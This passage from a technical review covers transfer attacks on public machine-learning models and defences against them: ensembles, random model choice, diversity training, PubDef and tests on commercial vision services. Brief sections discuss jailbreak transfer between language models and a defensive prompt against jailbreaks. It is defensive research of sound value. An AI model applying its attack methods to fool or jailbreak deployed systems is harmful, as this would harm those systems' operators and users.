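| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

SAR for the whole pool fell from 0.543 to 0.288 with six models and from 0.676 to 0.478 with eight. In the six-model pool, training on R1's outputs had little effect, but further training on Opus's outputs reduced the number of attacks needed by 44 per cent. In the eight-model pool, by contrast, training on R1's outputs accounted for most of the fall. After both rounds of training, one attack was almost always enough to break half of the six-model pool.

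In a third pool, of ten small models, training on R1's outputs reduced SAR by 15.0 per cent for an attacker who wanted to break 85 per cent of the models, while average individual robustness fell by only 5.3 per cent. This suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses, but doesn't prove it, because SAR also falls when models with unrelated weaknesses each become easier to break, and the two measures need not fall at the same rate. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides independent support for the shared-weakness explanation, reporting that training one language model on another's harmless answers made attacks carry over better between the two.

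The experiments did not include a comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher. Some or all of the fall could therefore be an effect of further training, which may weaken a model's refusals whoever the teacher is. The original pool also complicates the comparison because its six models were base models not trained to refuse harmful requests. Changes in that pool may partly reflect how well the models follow instructions.

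The estimates also depend on the attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with several other methods, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one method. In one of these tests, they compared eight published models with versions trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. But they selected the requests for the two groups separately, which makes the comparison less reliable.

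Pools of six, eight or ten models are much smaller than a hub, and the choice of models strongly affects the result. Adding five exact copies of model 1 to the five-model example would lower SAR from 0.6 to 0.3, even though an attacker would still need three inputs, so SAR values from pools of different sizes are hard to compare.

SAR also assumes the attacker can test inputs on every model in the pool, which is realistic for models on a public hub. A low SAR doesn't mean an attack will work on models outside the pool. The image Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on eight multimodal models would give that pool a SAR of 0.125, the lowest possible for eight models, yet it failed on every other model tested.

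### Different names, shared weaknesses

If models with different names and developers can share weaknesses, download counts by name may understate how concentrated the risk is. Longpre and colleagues correct for some of this by crediting downloads to base models, but their method can't detect a shared teacher, because models with different bases can learn from the same teacher.

Suppose that the invented hub's five models, which had 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of downloads, have the weaknesses in the five-model example, and that deployed systems use them in proportion to downloads. The most popular model is in half of the systems, but the first input breaks the three most popular models, which are in 85 per cent of them. Treating those three as one model raises the HHI from 0.325 to 0.735.

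SAR alone would not show this, because it counts every model equally. It would still be 0.6 for the whole pool if the first input broke the three least popular models, which are in only 30 per cent of the systems. An estimate of how many real systems one attack could reach would need to weight each model by its use.

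## Defending with several different models

A developer who does not want to depend on one downloaded model can use several. In a defensive ensemble, every input goes to all the models and the system combines their outputs, so fooling one model may not be enough. Alternatively, the system can use only one model for each request, picking it at random or by rotation. This is called a moving-target defence, because the model used may not be the one the attacker prepared for.

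### Combining answers or picking a model

Suppose a system takes a majority vote among models A, B and C, and an attacker has correctly guessed A and prepared an image that fools it. B and C will outvote A unless the image also fools one of them. Sending the image again won't help the attacker, because the same three models will give the same answers.

If the system picks one model at random, the image succeeds whenever it picks A, which is a third of the time, even if the image never works on B or C. The attacker can also keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. Random choice therefore helps most against someone who gets a single attempt, like Katzir and Elovici's attacker at the airport.

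Many ensembles average their models' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one very confident model can outweigh the others. Suppose three models classify an image of a stop sign, and the only possible answers are "stop sign" and "speed limit". Two models give "stop sign" a probability of 60 per cent, and the third, which the attacker has fooled, gives it 2 per cent. The average is 41 per cent, so the ensemble answers "speed limit" although two of its three models were right.

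### Why overlap matters more than numbers

Suppose an attacker has a large set of altered images, and each of three models gets 30 per cent of them wrong. If the models' failures are independent, the chance that an image fools at least two of them is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216$$

The result changes a great deal if the failures overlap differently:

| How the failures overlap | Majority vote fails | One model picked at random fails |
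|---|---:|---:|
| No image fools more than one model | 0% | 30% |
| Failures are independent | 21.6% | 30% |
| The same images fool all three | 30% | 30% |
| Every successful image fools exactly two | 45% | 30% |

In the last row, 15 per cent of the images fool A and B, 15 per cent fool A and C, and 15 per cent fool B and C. Each model still gets only 30 per cent wrong, but the vote does worse than any of them.

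Adding models helps only if they fail on different images. If an attack fools each model 30 per cent of the time, it would fool a majority vote of five models that fail independently 16.3 per cent of the time. If the models all fail on the same images, the rate stays at 30 per cent however many are added. Voting can also make a strong attack more successful. An attack that fools each of three models 70 per cent of the time, independently, fools the vote 78.4 per cent of the time.

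A stricter system could answer only when all three models agree. If each model failed independently on 30 per cent of the images, only 2.7 per cent would fool all three. But at least one model would fail on 65.7 per cent, and the system would reject most of those. The system would therefore be easier to disrupt than a single model for an attacker who only wants valid images rejected, as in Inkawhich and colleagues' Away From Start attack.

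### Ensembles of popular downloads

The 21.6 per cent figure applies to images that were not designed to fool several models at once. An attacker who expects an ensemble of the most popular downloads can design images that do, by downloading the same models and attacking them together as a surrogate ensemble.

Such an ensemble could do badly even if the attacker has none of its models. Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, which used three other models as surrogates, cut accuracy on pet photographs to 2.8 per cent for OpenAI's L/14, 4.3 per cent for OpenAI's B/32 and 2.1 per cent for LAION's L/14. A majority vote among these three needs at least two correct models, so it could be right on at most 4.6 per cent of the images, half the sum of their accuracies.

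*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure in ensembles of three, five and eight small networks. The networks were trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked with images prepared on separate ensembles. All three ensembles had about 94 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and zero under attack, with an attack budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). The test was strict, since an ensemble got credit for an image only if it classified all 30 altered versions correctly. But even with a third of that budget, the ensemble of eight did no better than the ensemble of three.

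Variants of one network also provide little variety. A defence called EMPIR took a vote among three versions of a network, two of which stored their numbers with only two or four bits. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an attack on the average of the three versions' probabilities cut accuracy to 1.5 per cent. Combining a popular model with its quantised copies is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

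Adding one unusual model does not protect an ensemble that decides by majority vote if the attack fools the other members. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on eight multimodal models, and it failed on every model outside that group. But if one of those outside models voted alongside the eight, it would be outvoted eight to one.

Models with different names may share weaknesses, so a developer could check a planned ensemble with the SAR measure from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. With three models, a SAR of 0.33 for breaking two-thirds of the pool on a given image means that one altered input breaks two models, which defeats a majority vote. A SAR of 0.67 means that breaking two models takes two separate inputs, neither of which defeats the vote. However, a high SAR may only mean that the test attack was weak.

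### Training members to fail differently

Several research groups have tried to train the models in an ensemble together so that they fail on different inputs. Their methods differ mainly in what they measure and control.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, varied the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Their method is called adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. Every member should rank "dog" first for a photograph of a dog, but one might give its remaining probability to "cat" and another to "horse". An attacker should then find it harder to push them all towards the same mistake. For each model, they removed the correct class from the list of probabilities and scaled the rest to length 1. They defined diversity as

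$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

where each column of $M$ is one model's scaled list. For two models this equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if both give all their remaining probability to "cat", and 1 if one chooses "cat" and the other "horse". If one chooses "cat" and the other splits its probability evenly between the two, it is 0.5. Training rewards high diversity. It also rewards some uncertainty in the combined answer, because otherwise the models could give "dog" all the probability and leave nothing to vary.

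In the original tests on CIFAR-10, ADP raised the accuracy of a three-model ensemble under PGD with a budget of 0.01 from 23.4 to 48.4 per cent. But PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction every time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26 per cent, and using 250 steps cut it to 10 per cent. Repeated runs and a second attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

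The same re-evaluation covered an ensemble whose members each learned a different yes-or-no task based on a random division of the classes. Its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent. The original results showed accuracy of nearly 40 per cent even with a budget of 0.5, which was a warning sign. An attacker with that budget can turn any image plain grey, so the original attack must have been failing for some technical reason.

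Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to make attacks transfer less by pushing the members' gradients apart. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big)$$

where $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the losses of two members and the sum covers every pair. The exponential gives the most similar pairs the most weight. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested five-model ensembles against five transfer attacks. The one that did the GAL ensemble the most harm left it with 50.0 per cent accuracy and an ordinary ensemble with 10.2 per cent. The price was a fall in accuracy on ordinary images from 88.9 to 84.0 per cent.

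DVERGE works on the faint patterns in images that models learn to rely on. Inkawhich, who later led the 2023 study of popular encoders, was one of its developers. The method takes two training photographs, say of a car and a dog, and alters the car within a budget until a hidden layer of model A responds to it much as it does to the dog. Models B and C then learn to label the altered image as a car. All the models take turns, so each learns to resist the patterns that mislead the others. Model $i$ minimises

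$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

where $x'_j$ is an image altered to mislead model $j$, $y_s$ is its correct label and $L_i$ is model $i$'s loss.

In a three-model DVERGE ensemble, only 3 to 6 per cent of the images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for ADP. The GAL ensemble had a weak pair, with over 80 per cent of attacks transferring between two of its members. Yang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of whole three-model ensembles with a budget of 0.03:

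| Training method | Ordinary images | Transfer attack, ordinary surrogates | Transfer attack, surrogates trained the same way | White-box attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | – | 48.2% |

DVERGE's accuracy fell by more than half when the attacker trained surrogates with the same method, and an attacker who had its weights defeated it almost completely. An adversarially trained ensemble held up much better under attack but misclassified nearly a quarter of ordinary images. Increasing the ensemble size from three models to eight raised DVERGE's accuracy under the ordinary transfer attack to 65.0 per cent but lowered GAL's to 21.7 per cent.

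*TRS* (2021) offers a reason why separating the gradients is not enough. A gradient describes the loss only at the image itself. If it changes quickly nearby, two models' gradients can be at right angles at the original image and line up after a small alteration. For each pair of models $F$ and $G$, TRS therefore adds two penalties to the training loss:

$$\lambda_a \big|\cos(\nabla \ell_F, \nabla \ell_G)\big| + \lambda_b \max_{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_\infty \le \delta}\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_F\rVert_2 + \lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_G\rVert_2\big)$$

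The first is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. The second makes the gradients less steep at the nearby image where they are steepest, which also tends to make the loss smoother.

Against white-box PGD with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.01, TRS kept 50.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1 for DVERGE, 9.0 for ADP and 8.3 for GAL. Without the smoothness penalty, accuracy was zero. Doubling the budget to 0.02, or about 5/255, cut TRS's accuracy to 15.1 per cent.

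These experiments used small networks and small images, and a developer who downloads large encoders could not easily repeat the training. ZePAD, which combines three encoders, is closer to what such a developer could build, but Lei and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had all three.

### Whether random choice survives a better attack

Picking one model at random for each request is attractive because only that model has to run. Researchers usually test such a system with attacks that try to raise the average loss of its members. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this test can make the defence look much stronger than it is.

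Suppose an image has two values and the attacker's change can have a total length of at most 1. Raising the first value by 0.9 fools model A, and raising the second by 0.9 fools model B. An attack on the models' average loss may raise both values by 0.71, which fools neither model. An attacker who targets only A succeeds on the half of requests that A handles.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time. It adjusts the alteration to fool each model and keeps the adjustment only if the models' average accuracy does not rise. They tried it on a published defence with two models, one adversarially trained and the other trained on images that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the pair's accuracy was 61.1 per cent against the averaging attack and 40.7 per cent against ARC. The adversarially trained model alone scored 45.7 per cent under PGD.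 When they varied how often the system picked each model, always using the adversarially trained one gave the best result.

They also picked at random from three DVERGE models. Accuracy was 43.4 per cent against the averaging attack but 14.9 per cent against ARC. If each alteration had fooled only one member, accuracy would have stayed near 67 per cent, so most must have fooled two or all three. Training that separates the members' gradients can make the problem worse, because it weakens the averaging attack without necessarily making the system harder to fool.

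A developer may do better by putting the same effort into one model. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained four models, each to resist attacks from a different public model. A system that picked one of the four at random was right 73 per cent of the time when attacker and defender both chose their probabilities as well as possible. A single model trained against all four attacks was right more than 90 per cent of the time against each attack.

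If a system changes models on a timetable, an attacker can identify the current one and attack before the next change. Choosing a model at random for each request prevents this, provided the attacker cannot influence the choice. If the system chose by hashing the image, for example, an attacker who knew the rule could alter an unimportant pixel until the system picked the desired model. Rotation makes an earlier identification outdated, but an attacker who knows every model in the pool can prepare for all of them. Adding models the attacker does not have is therefore more useful than reshuffling familiar ones.

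### What variety costs

A vote among three models of similar size takes about three times as much computation as using one. Choosing one of the three at random avoids most of the extra computation, but the system must keep all three ready.

Training members to differ takes even more computation. On one graphics processor, Yang and colleagues needed 1 hour to train three small networks in the ordinary way, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL and 10.5 with DVERGE. Sitawarin and colleagues found DVERGE hard to train on other datasets, and they left both DVERGE and TRS out of their ImageNet comparison because of the computation required. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), later methods use faster but weaker attacks during training to save time.

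The members can also become less accurate. ADP raised the error rates of individual networks on CIFAR-10 from 8.3–8.7 per cent to 9.3–9.9 per cent. The ensemble's error rate still fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 per cent, because combining the members' predictions corrected some of their individual mistakes. A system that picked one of these networks at random would lose that benefit and have an error rate of about 9.5 per cent.

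The operator has to check and maintain the files, updates and supporting code of each extra model. If one of three models contains a backdoor of the kind Gu and colleagues described, the other two can outvote it, but if the system picks a model at random for each request, the backdoored one would handle a third of them. Schneier's objection that a network with two operating systems is open to attacks on either also applies to random choice. Malicious code that runs when a model loads is more dangerous than a backdoor, because it could take over the whole system regardless of what the other models answer.

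### When one uncommon model would do as well

For a search system, one less popular text encoder may give nearly all the protection of an ensemble. Li and colleagues' hostile passages worked less than 1 per cent of the time on encoders they were not designed to attack. If the attacker has guessed wrongly, adding two more encoders would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point and roughly triple the work of encoding documents and queries. Using a less popular encoder, like secrecy, works best when outsiders cannot query the system freely.

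An uncommon image encoder gives less protection because attacks on images can transfer well even between different architectures, as Inkawhich and colleagues found. A developer of an image system would usually do better to start with one model that resists attack well. If the developer then adds other models and takes a majority vote, most of the voting models should be ones the attacker cannot download. Otherwise, the attacker can prepare an image directly against a majority of them.

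## Training a model against attacks made on public models

A developer who wants a single model that resists attack can download the same public models an attacker would, prepare attacks on them and train a new model to withstand those attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues presented such a defence, PubDef, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The public models, which serve as the defender's surrogates, supply altered images for training but are not part of the finished system, so PubDef is not a defensive ensemble.

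The earlier paper *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also trained models on attacks computed on fixed, pretrained models, but alternated these with attacks on the model being trained. PubDef is designed for a weaker attacker, so it leaves out attacks on the model being trained.

### The assumed attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues make four assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker has the weights of every public model for the target's task and can use any known algorithm to attack them.
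- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, because suitable data are unavailable or the work would cost more than the attack is worth.
- The attacker can send the target one or more altered inputs, but not the long series of queries needed to search for a weakness.
- The attacker does not know the target's weights or training data.

PubDef is meant to work alongside other measures. Keeping the weights secret prevents white-box attacks, and query limits and monitoring can stop someone who probes the system repeatedly. Neither approach stops an attacker who prepares an image on a public model and sends it once. Sitawarin and colleagues' conference slides compare the three measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. PubDef's assumptions fit best where a failed attempt exposes the attacker at once, as in authentication.

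### Why one model does better than four

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a game. The attacker chooses a surrogate and an algorithm, and the defender chooses a model. The defender's payoff is that model's accuracy on the altered images. With $s$ surrogates and $a$ algorithms, the attacker has $s \times a$ possible attacks. A payoff matrix lists the accuracy for every combination of attack and model.

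In a simple version, the defender has one model trained against each attack. Suppose there are two surrogates, one algorithm and these invented payoffs:

| Defender's model | Attack from surrogate 1 | Attack from surrogate 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained against surrogate 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Trained against surrogate 2 | 50% | 95% |

A defender who always used the same model would be right only half the time, because the attacker would use the other surrogate. If the defender picks between the models at random with equal probability, accuracy is 72.5 per cent whatever the attacker does. The attacker can prevent the defender from doing better than that by also choosing at random. This is an equilibrium, since neither side can improve its result by changing only its own probabilities.

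Sitawarin and colleagues got 73 per cent accuracy by choosing randomly among four models. This is the equilibrium of the real game, which used CIFAR-10 and PGD. Random choice can only average the accuracies of the existing models, and each was much less accurate against attacks it had not been trained on.

A single model trained on all the attacks adds a row to the matrix, and that row can have high values in every column. Sitawarin and colleagues trained one on an equal mixture of the four attacks, and it scored 96.3, 90.4, 94.6 and 96.0 per cent against them. An attacker who knew these figures would always use the second surrogate, so the defender can count on only 90.4 per cent, which is 17 points better than random choice. A better result may be possible, because there is no known efficient way to find the equilibrium when the defender can choose any weights.

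### The training loss

PubDef looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \sum_{i=1}^{sa} \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x'_i),y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the defended model, $x$ an ordinary image, $y$ its correct label and $x'_i$ the image after attack $i$. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary images and the second rewards accuracy on altered ones. The weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1 and set how much each attack counts.

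Standard adversarial training has a similar formula, but it computes new attacks on the model as the model changes, so the model has to resist anything the attacker could do within the budget. PubDef's altered images do not depend on $\theta$, so the developer can prepare them once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that, for 50 passes through the data, PubDef and its preparation together take about half as long as standard adversarial training.

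On CIFAR-10, picking one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as any other weighting tested. On ImageNet, random picking gave 58.6 per cent accuracy under the worst attack, equal weights gave 62.3, and giving more weight to attacks that currently caused a high loss gave 63.0.

### Choosing the surrogates

Training against every public model would be expensive and, it turns out, mostly unnecessary. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a surrogate had been trained mattered most, and they sorted public models into four groups:

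1. Models trained in the ordinary way.
2. Models adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks.
3. Models adversarially trained against l2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change.
4. Models trained to cope with ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur.

The developer takes the most robust public model from each of the last three groups and any model from the first. After training, the developer tests the result against attacks from all the public models and replaces a chosen model if another in its group produces a stronger attack. CIFAR-10 needed no replacements, while ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, needed one each. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had only three groups because public l2-trained models were hard to find.

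Leaving out a group on CIFAR-10 had very different effects depending on the group:

| Surrogates used in training | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---:|
| One from each group | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 83.4% |
| No l-infinity model | 80.6% |
| No l2 model | 60.1% |
| No corruption model | 56.9% |

Training on more surrogates from the same groups had much less effect. Increasing the number from 4 to 8, 12 or all 24 raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. This is probably because attacks from one group tend to resemble each other, so the extra surrogates add little. The average cosine similarity between attacks was 0.23 within the l-infinity group and 0.24 within the l2 group.

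The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The similarity was only 0.04 among ordinary models, yet PubDef also resisted attacks from ordinary models it had not trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues also report that, for the l-infinity and l2 groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the attacks on an image. But the most directions possible was 43, even though an image has 3,072 values, because each group had only 44 attacks.

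The choice of model within each group also affects accuracy. With one randomly chosen model from each group, accuracy under the worst attack averaged 77.3 per cent, 11 points lower than with the recommended choice.

### The test against 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 11 attack algorithms and 24 public models, half of them trained for some kind of robustness. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. A dash means no result.

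| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
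| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses between 0.2 and 5.3 points of accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 11 to 17 for standard adversarial training. The ensemble methods DVERGE and TRS, even with adversarial training added, did worse than PubDef. DVERGE's training evidently failed on CIFAR-100, so that result is weak evidence about the method.

In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues used TRS's penalties to make one new model's gradients differ from those of the public models. That model scored 49.9 per cent under the worst attack, far below the model trained on the attacks themselves.

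PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy against those was 90.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 52.6 on CIFAR-100 and 70.6 on ImageNet. Against the worst attack it had not trained on, accuracy was lower by 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points respectively. The rule for choosing surrogates already took into account attacks from all the public models, so the other surrogates were not entirely new to the defence. This matters least on CIFAR-10, where no replacement was needed.

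Combining public models did not make the attacks more effective. Sitawarin and colleagues built three surrogate ensembles, each with one model from every group, and used all 11 algorithms on them. The best of these attacks left PubDef with 91.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best attack using a single surrogate left it with 88.6 per cent. But each ensemble took a simple average of only four surrogates' outputs, and later researchers have used 20 or more surrogates with better methods.

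The test also assumes that the attacker uses the same surrogate and algorithm for every image. The threat model allows several attempts, so an attacker could send several versions of one image and succeed if any of them worked. PubDef's accuracy under that stricter test must be the same or lower, but Sitawarin and colleagues do not report it.

### How large the advantage is

The comparison may be unfair to standard adversarial training on two of the three datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues' list of public surrogate models appears to include the adversarially trained models they compared with PubDef on those datasets. Unless they excluded attacks that used a model as its own surrogate, the attacker had the exact weights of the adversarially trained models but not PubDef's.

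Other studies suggest that adversarially trained models do better on ImageNet when the attacker lacks their weights. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested LGV, a strong transfer attack, which succeeded 87.39 per cent of the time against an ordinary model and 2.17 per cent of the time against an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model came from the same 2020 study as Sitawarin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison model.

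Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested 17 defended ImageNet models, which averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 63.5 per cent under the most damaging transfer attack, about the same as PubDef's 63.0. The 66 defended CIFAR-10 models they tested averaged 87.7 and 70.5 per cent. The comparison with PubDef is rough because its test used different models and attacks. The results support PubDef's large lead on CIFAR-10, but suggest that its 27-point lead on ImageNet would be much smaller against a privately trained rival. PubDef's higher accuracy on ordinary images does not depend on the attack.

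Fenaux and colleagues also found that attacks on a defended model work better when the surrogate is defended too. On CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate increased one attack's damage from 3.4 to 17.2 points. Many earlier tests used only undefended surrogates, which made defences look too strong. The PubDef test avoided this problem because half of its surrogates were defended.

A fixed set of training attacks can still become outdated. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports attack success rates of 89.7 to 96.2 per cent against three models defended by the 2017 ensemble method. No published attack seems to have been designed to break PubDef, so the evidence for it comes mainly from its developers' tests.

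### Attackers outside the threat model

An attacker with PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero using ordinary PGD. It is also weak against repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. They also tried adding random noise to every input, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell which changes helped. These are the CIFAR-10 results with the stronger of two noise levels:

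| Model | Ordinary images | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Undefended, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Standard adversarial training, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef does slightly better under attack than standard adversarial training and is still about 4 points more accurate on ordinary images. But the noise lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by 7 points, so PubDef can protect a model with nearly no loss of accuracy only if something else stops repeated queries. An attacker could also reduce the effect of the noise by sending each version of an image several times and averaging the answers, although this would take more queries.

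The assumption that the attacker cannot train a model is probably the weakest. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect data, use the target to label it and train a private surrogate. *TEESlice* (2024), a study of models partly hidden in secure hardware, considers attackers who avoid training from scratch by identifying the public model behind a target and using it as the starting point for their own copy.

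### The same idea for fine-tuned speech models

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defence against such an attacker, using speech recognisers fine-tuned from public models, including OpenAI's Whisper. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Faint noise computed on the public model raised the average error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent.

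The simplest version of the defence fine-tunes the model on attacks computed on the original public model. The full TransferBreaker method also uses attacks that combine the gradients of the public model and the model in training, and adds a penalty that keeps the trained model's features for an altered recording close to the public model's features for the clean one. The table shows word error rates (lower is better) for a medium-sized Whisper model on Polish. In the last column, the attacker knew the full method and used it to train a surrogate from the same public model on different data.

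| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary speech | Attack on the public model | Attack on the attacker's own surrogate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 12.9% | 44.0% | – |
| Attacks on the public model only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Training on attacks from the public model halved the error rate compared with standard adversarial fine-tuning, which supports the idea behind PubDef in a very different task. But most of the protection disappeared when the attacker trained a surrogate. Full TransferBreaker restored part of the protection but still got 44 words wrong for every 100 in the transcript. The targets trained for only four passes over about 30 hours of recordings, so an attacker would not need enormous resources to train a comparable surrogate.

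### Other defensive uses of surrogates

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained detectors of manipulated faces on attacks from five models. Attacks from other architectures succeeded against the undefended detectors 68.7 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to 34.2 per cent when each detector trained on PGD attacks against its own architecture, and to 14.4 per cent when it trained on PGD attacks from all five. The detectors had an advantage because the test attacks came from the same five models. On test images from a different collection, training on all five reduced the success rate only from 55.8 to 54.1 per cent, and some of the other training methods made the detectors easier to fool.

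A developer can also use surrogates to defend a model without changing it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, trained a separate network to remove attacks from images before they reach the classifier. After each batch of training images, their method switches to attacking another pretrained model, favouring one whose outputs differ from those of the last. They report average defence rates above 95.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71.5 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet. The network could protect a downloaded model whose weights are frozen, but an attacker who trained a similar network could include it when computing the attack.

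Defenders can use surrogate models to help protect language models whose weights they cannot access. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) tested a short defensive text that was optimised on one model and added to the prompts of another. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B cut one jailbreak method's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92 to 2 per cent.

### Why the defended model cannot be a public download

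PubDef requires secret weights, and the weights of an unmodified download are public, even if someone trained the model with PubDef before uploading it. Each developer has to train a private copy and keep it on servers they control, since attackers can extract a model from an app or device.

Hiding that a model is defended matters much less. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that revealing this would raise an attacker's success rate by at most about one percentage point in their tests.

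Models trained privately with the same recipe may still share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks carried over well between defences with similar robust behaviour, but poorly from ordinary CLIP to a robust encoder. PubDef's code is public, so an attacker could train a model with the same recipe and use it as a surrogate.

A developer who keeps a public encoder frozen can make only the classification layer private. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), training this layer on attacks from a fixed surrogate model raised accuracy under one attack from 7.7 to 66 per cent. But an attacker with the same encoder could compute new attacks on its features, including ones the layer was not trained on.

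## How exposed deployed systems are

Researchers have fooled several commercial products with altered inputs, in one case by attacking a public model that the product used unchanged. There is no publicly documented crime in which the attacker guessed that a system used a popular public model and prepared the attack on a downloaded copy. Criminals may have easier methods, but such an attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards.

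### Tests on commercial vision services

The largest early test of transfer attacks on live services is now mainly of historical interest. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent altered photographs to image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They prepared the attacks on standard architectures such as ResNet and VGG, without knowing or trying to find out which models the services used. They used 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack algorithm. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female, every combination altered the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 images.

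The table shows the average results for objects with ResNet surrogates. The last column counts images to which the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The services return several labels per image, so a wrong label can appear alongside the right one. The middle column also includes any mistakes the services would have made on the original photographs.

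Mao and colleagues describe these averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect, because they include weak attacks as well as strong ones. Their separate analysis of VGG surrogates implies that the best algorithm and surrogate would have succeeded about 45 per cent of the time against Google and 29 per cent against AWS. The best algorithm was FGSM, which is similar to PGD but takes only one step.

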